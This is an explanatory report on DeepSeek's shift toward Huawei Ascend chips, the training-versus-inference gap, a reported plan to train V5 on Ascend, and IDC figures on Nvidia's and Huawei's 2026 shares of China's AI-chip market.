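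They also disagree about whether relaxing the controls would bring Chinese developers back to Nvidia. Events in 2026 suggest it would not, at least not quickly. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, the Chinese government had already shifted to promoting domestic chips. Mowshowitz expected Beijing to step in whenever Nvidia's sales threatened Huawei's growth. One analyst he cited in his review of reactions to the interview made the same prediction and estimated that Huawei could meet only 1 to 4 percent of China's demand. Huang could still argue that Beijing adopted this policy because of the controls. Nobody can test that, because the controls have been in place since 2022.

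ChinaTalk thought both sides were paying too much attention to chip sales. Chinese factories need foreign equipment to make even the small number of AI chips they produce, so controls on that equipment could limit Huawei directly. The publication supported the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply such controls to all of China rather than to named companies. The bill would also restrict the servicing of machines already installed there and set a deadline for allied countries to join in. Under this approach, the danger Huang described would depend more on how many chips Huawei could make than on whose chips DeepSeek preferred.

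The Chinese government doesn't seem to have commented on DeepSeek's decision to withhold V4 from Nvidia and AMD before release. Chinese officials and newspapers wrote instead about self-reliance, mostly about whether Chinese chips could train large models, not just run them.

### Why training matters more than inference

Early access to V4 helped Huawei only with inference, which means running a finished model. A model that runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips reduces the number of Nvidia chips DeepSeek needs to serve customers, but DeepSeek could still need Nvidia chips to build new models. If it does, the United States can still slow it down by restricting chip exports.

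Moving inference to a new chip can be quick. Huawei's leaders decided on 28 January 2025 to support DeepSeek on the company's cloud service. Within two days, the companies had V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips, according to a book quoted by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe. The reported attempt to train R2 on Ascend, however, went on for months and failed.

Training is harder than inference because, after producing an answer, the chips must compare it with the desired one, work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then adjust the weights. This requires them to keep several extra numbers for every weight and exchange far more data. Feng reported that the Shenzhen government compared inference to a one-way road and training to a road with added flyovers and loops.

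The difficulty also depends on the stage of training. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, while post-training uses much less data to teach the model to follow instructions and do particular tasks.

### Post-training V4 on Huawei's chips

In June 2026, a research team announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team came from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, two other research institutions in the city and Huawei. It could work without DeepSeek's participation because the weights were public. Feng's source for the announcement was a social media post by the Shenzhen government.

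The researchers adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas many projects save memory by training only a small addition to a model. 快科技 reported that the work took a month and included more than 1,500 training steps, each ending with an update to the weights. The chips used 34.9 percent of their theoretical computing power, and the team recorded no invalid numbers or skipped steps. To test the result, the team prepared 3,000 examples of mathematical modelling problems. The trained model's score on one test of such problems rose by more than five percentage points.

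This was an advance for the 910C, but the run was short. At the final speed of 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps would take a little over 11 hours. The actual training took longer because the early steps were slower, and 快科技 mentions several days of continuous training. DeepSeek's full training run for V3 took about 57 days on twice as many chips. The experiment shows that a cluster of Ascend chips can carry out every part of the training process for a very large model, but not that it can do so for two months without serious faults.

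The Shenzhen government went further, writing in the text carried by 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026) that Chinese computing power could already handle training top models. Cailianshe was more careful, noting that the work had involved no pre-training and that Chinese chips were still used mainly for inference.

### The reported plan for V5

On 3 November, Cailianshe cited several unnamed people in the industry as saying that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips. Cailianshe wrote that success would show for the first time that a leading Chinese model can be pre-trained on Chinese hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits STAR Market Daily, but its link leads to Cailianshe's website, so the two articles are almost certainly the same report.

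The widely repeated details, the Ascend 950 chip and the year 2027, have a weaker source. They appear in 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), which took them from another Chinese outlet, Caiwen, and carries a notice that AI generated the text. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives the same chip and year. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei seems to have confirmed the plan.

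金融界 also states that Ascend chips ran only inference for the previous generation, although Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used Ascend for some of V4's training. Cailianshe wrote more cautiously that Ascend had "mainly" run inference.

DeepSeek's general move toward Chinese chips is better supported than the details. Liang had already called training on Chinese chips a major priority. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

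Whether the plan works may depend on chip supply. Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 Ascend 950 chips. That is more than a third of the number of AI chips Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and most of those were probably less powerful. V5 may need far fewer if it is smaller, or if DeepSeek is willing to train it for longer.

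A successful V5 would also strengthen Huang's argument. DeepSeek would probably choose the model's dimensions and number formats to suit the chips it trained on, and engineers elsewhere couldn't undo those choices just by writing new kernels. They could still adapt an open model to Nvidia's chips, though it might run less efficiently than one designed for those chips.

### Whether other developers followed

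DeepSeek's decision can't change the world chip market unless other companies do the same. There seem to be no reports of another Chinese developer withholding a model from Nvidia and AMD before a major launch. Moonshot and Alibaba both continued to work with the American chipmakers. Alibaba did so even though it owns T-Head, which designs AI chips and would gain if Alibaba's models ran badly on American ones.

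Chinese developers have also said little about training on Chinese chips. 快科技 wrote in September that none of the largest released models from Baidu, Moonshot and Alibaba had been advertised as trained on them. Those models, ERNIE 5.0, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, each have more than 2 trillion parameters. A company could use Chinese chips without advertising it, but it would have little reason to keep quiet about an achievement that officials want to celebrate. 快科技 wrote that even partly training a 2-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips would be a milestone.

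MiniMax came closest to DeepSeek's approach when it promoted its M4 model with speed figures from Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but that was a publicity choice and isn't evidence that MiniMax withheld the model from anyone. Major Chinese launches now normally include support for Chinese chips, but DeepSeek still appears to be the only company to have excluded American chipmakers.

### Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the Chinese market

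Nvidia lost a good deal of ground in China in 2026. Its share of the market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of the year, and Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives the number of chips and the shares of smaller companies. Both articles use data from IDC, which also published figures for 2025:

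| Company | Chips in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Chips, January to June 2026 | Share, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | about 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 7% | not given | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 3% | not given | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 3% | not given | 4% |
| Hygon | not given | not given | not given | 3% |

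Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from the first half of 2025, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. The five Chinese companies in the table together had 47 percent of the market in 2026, and IDC tracked six more. These figures are consistent with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

Nvidia still did much better than some analysts had expected. In December 2025, Bernstein Research predicted that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall to 8 percent in 2026 and that Huawei's would rise to about half, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Bernstein was forecasting a full year and may have measured the market differently, but Nvidia would have to sell almost nothing in the second half to come close to 8 percent.

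IDC's market shares are based on the number of chips shipped, not their computing power. Matching one Nvidia B200 takes three or four of Huawei's best chips, although Nvidia's total may include many weaker models made for China. IDC didn't specify which products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which US rules bar from China.

V4 can hardly have caused much of this change, because DeepSeek released it less than ten weeks before the end of the period and companies usually order large numbers of chips months ahead. IDC attributed the change to American export controls, which had limited Nvidia's supply while Chinese competitors expanded. The figures also cover only China, where the government favours domestic chips. Huang's prediction was about buyers in countries such as India, who are free to choose Nvidia, so sales figures from those countries would test it much better.
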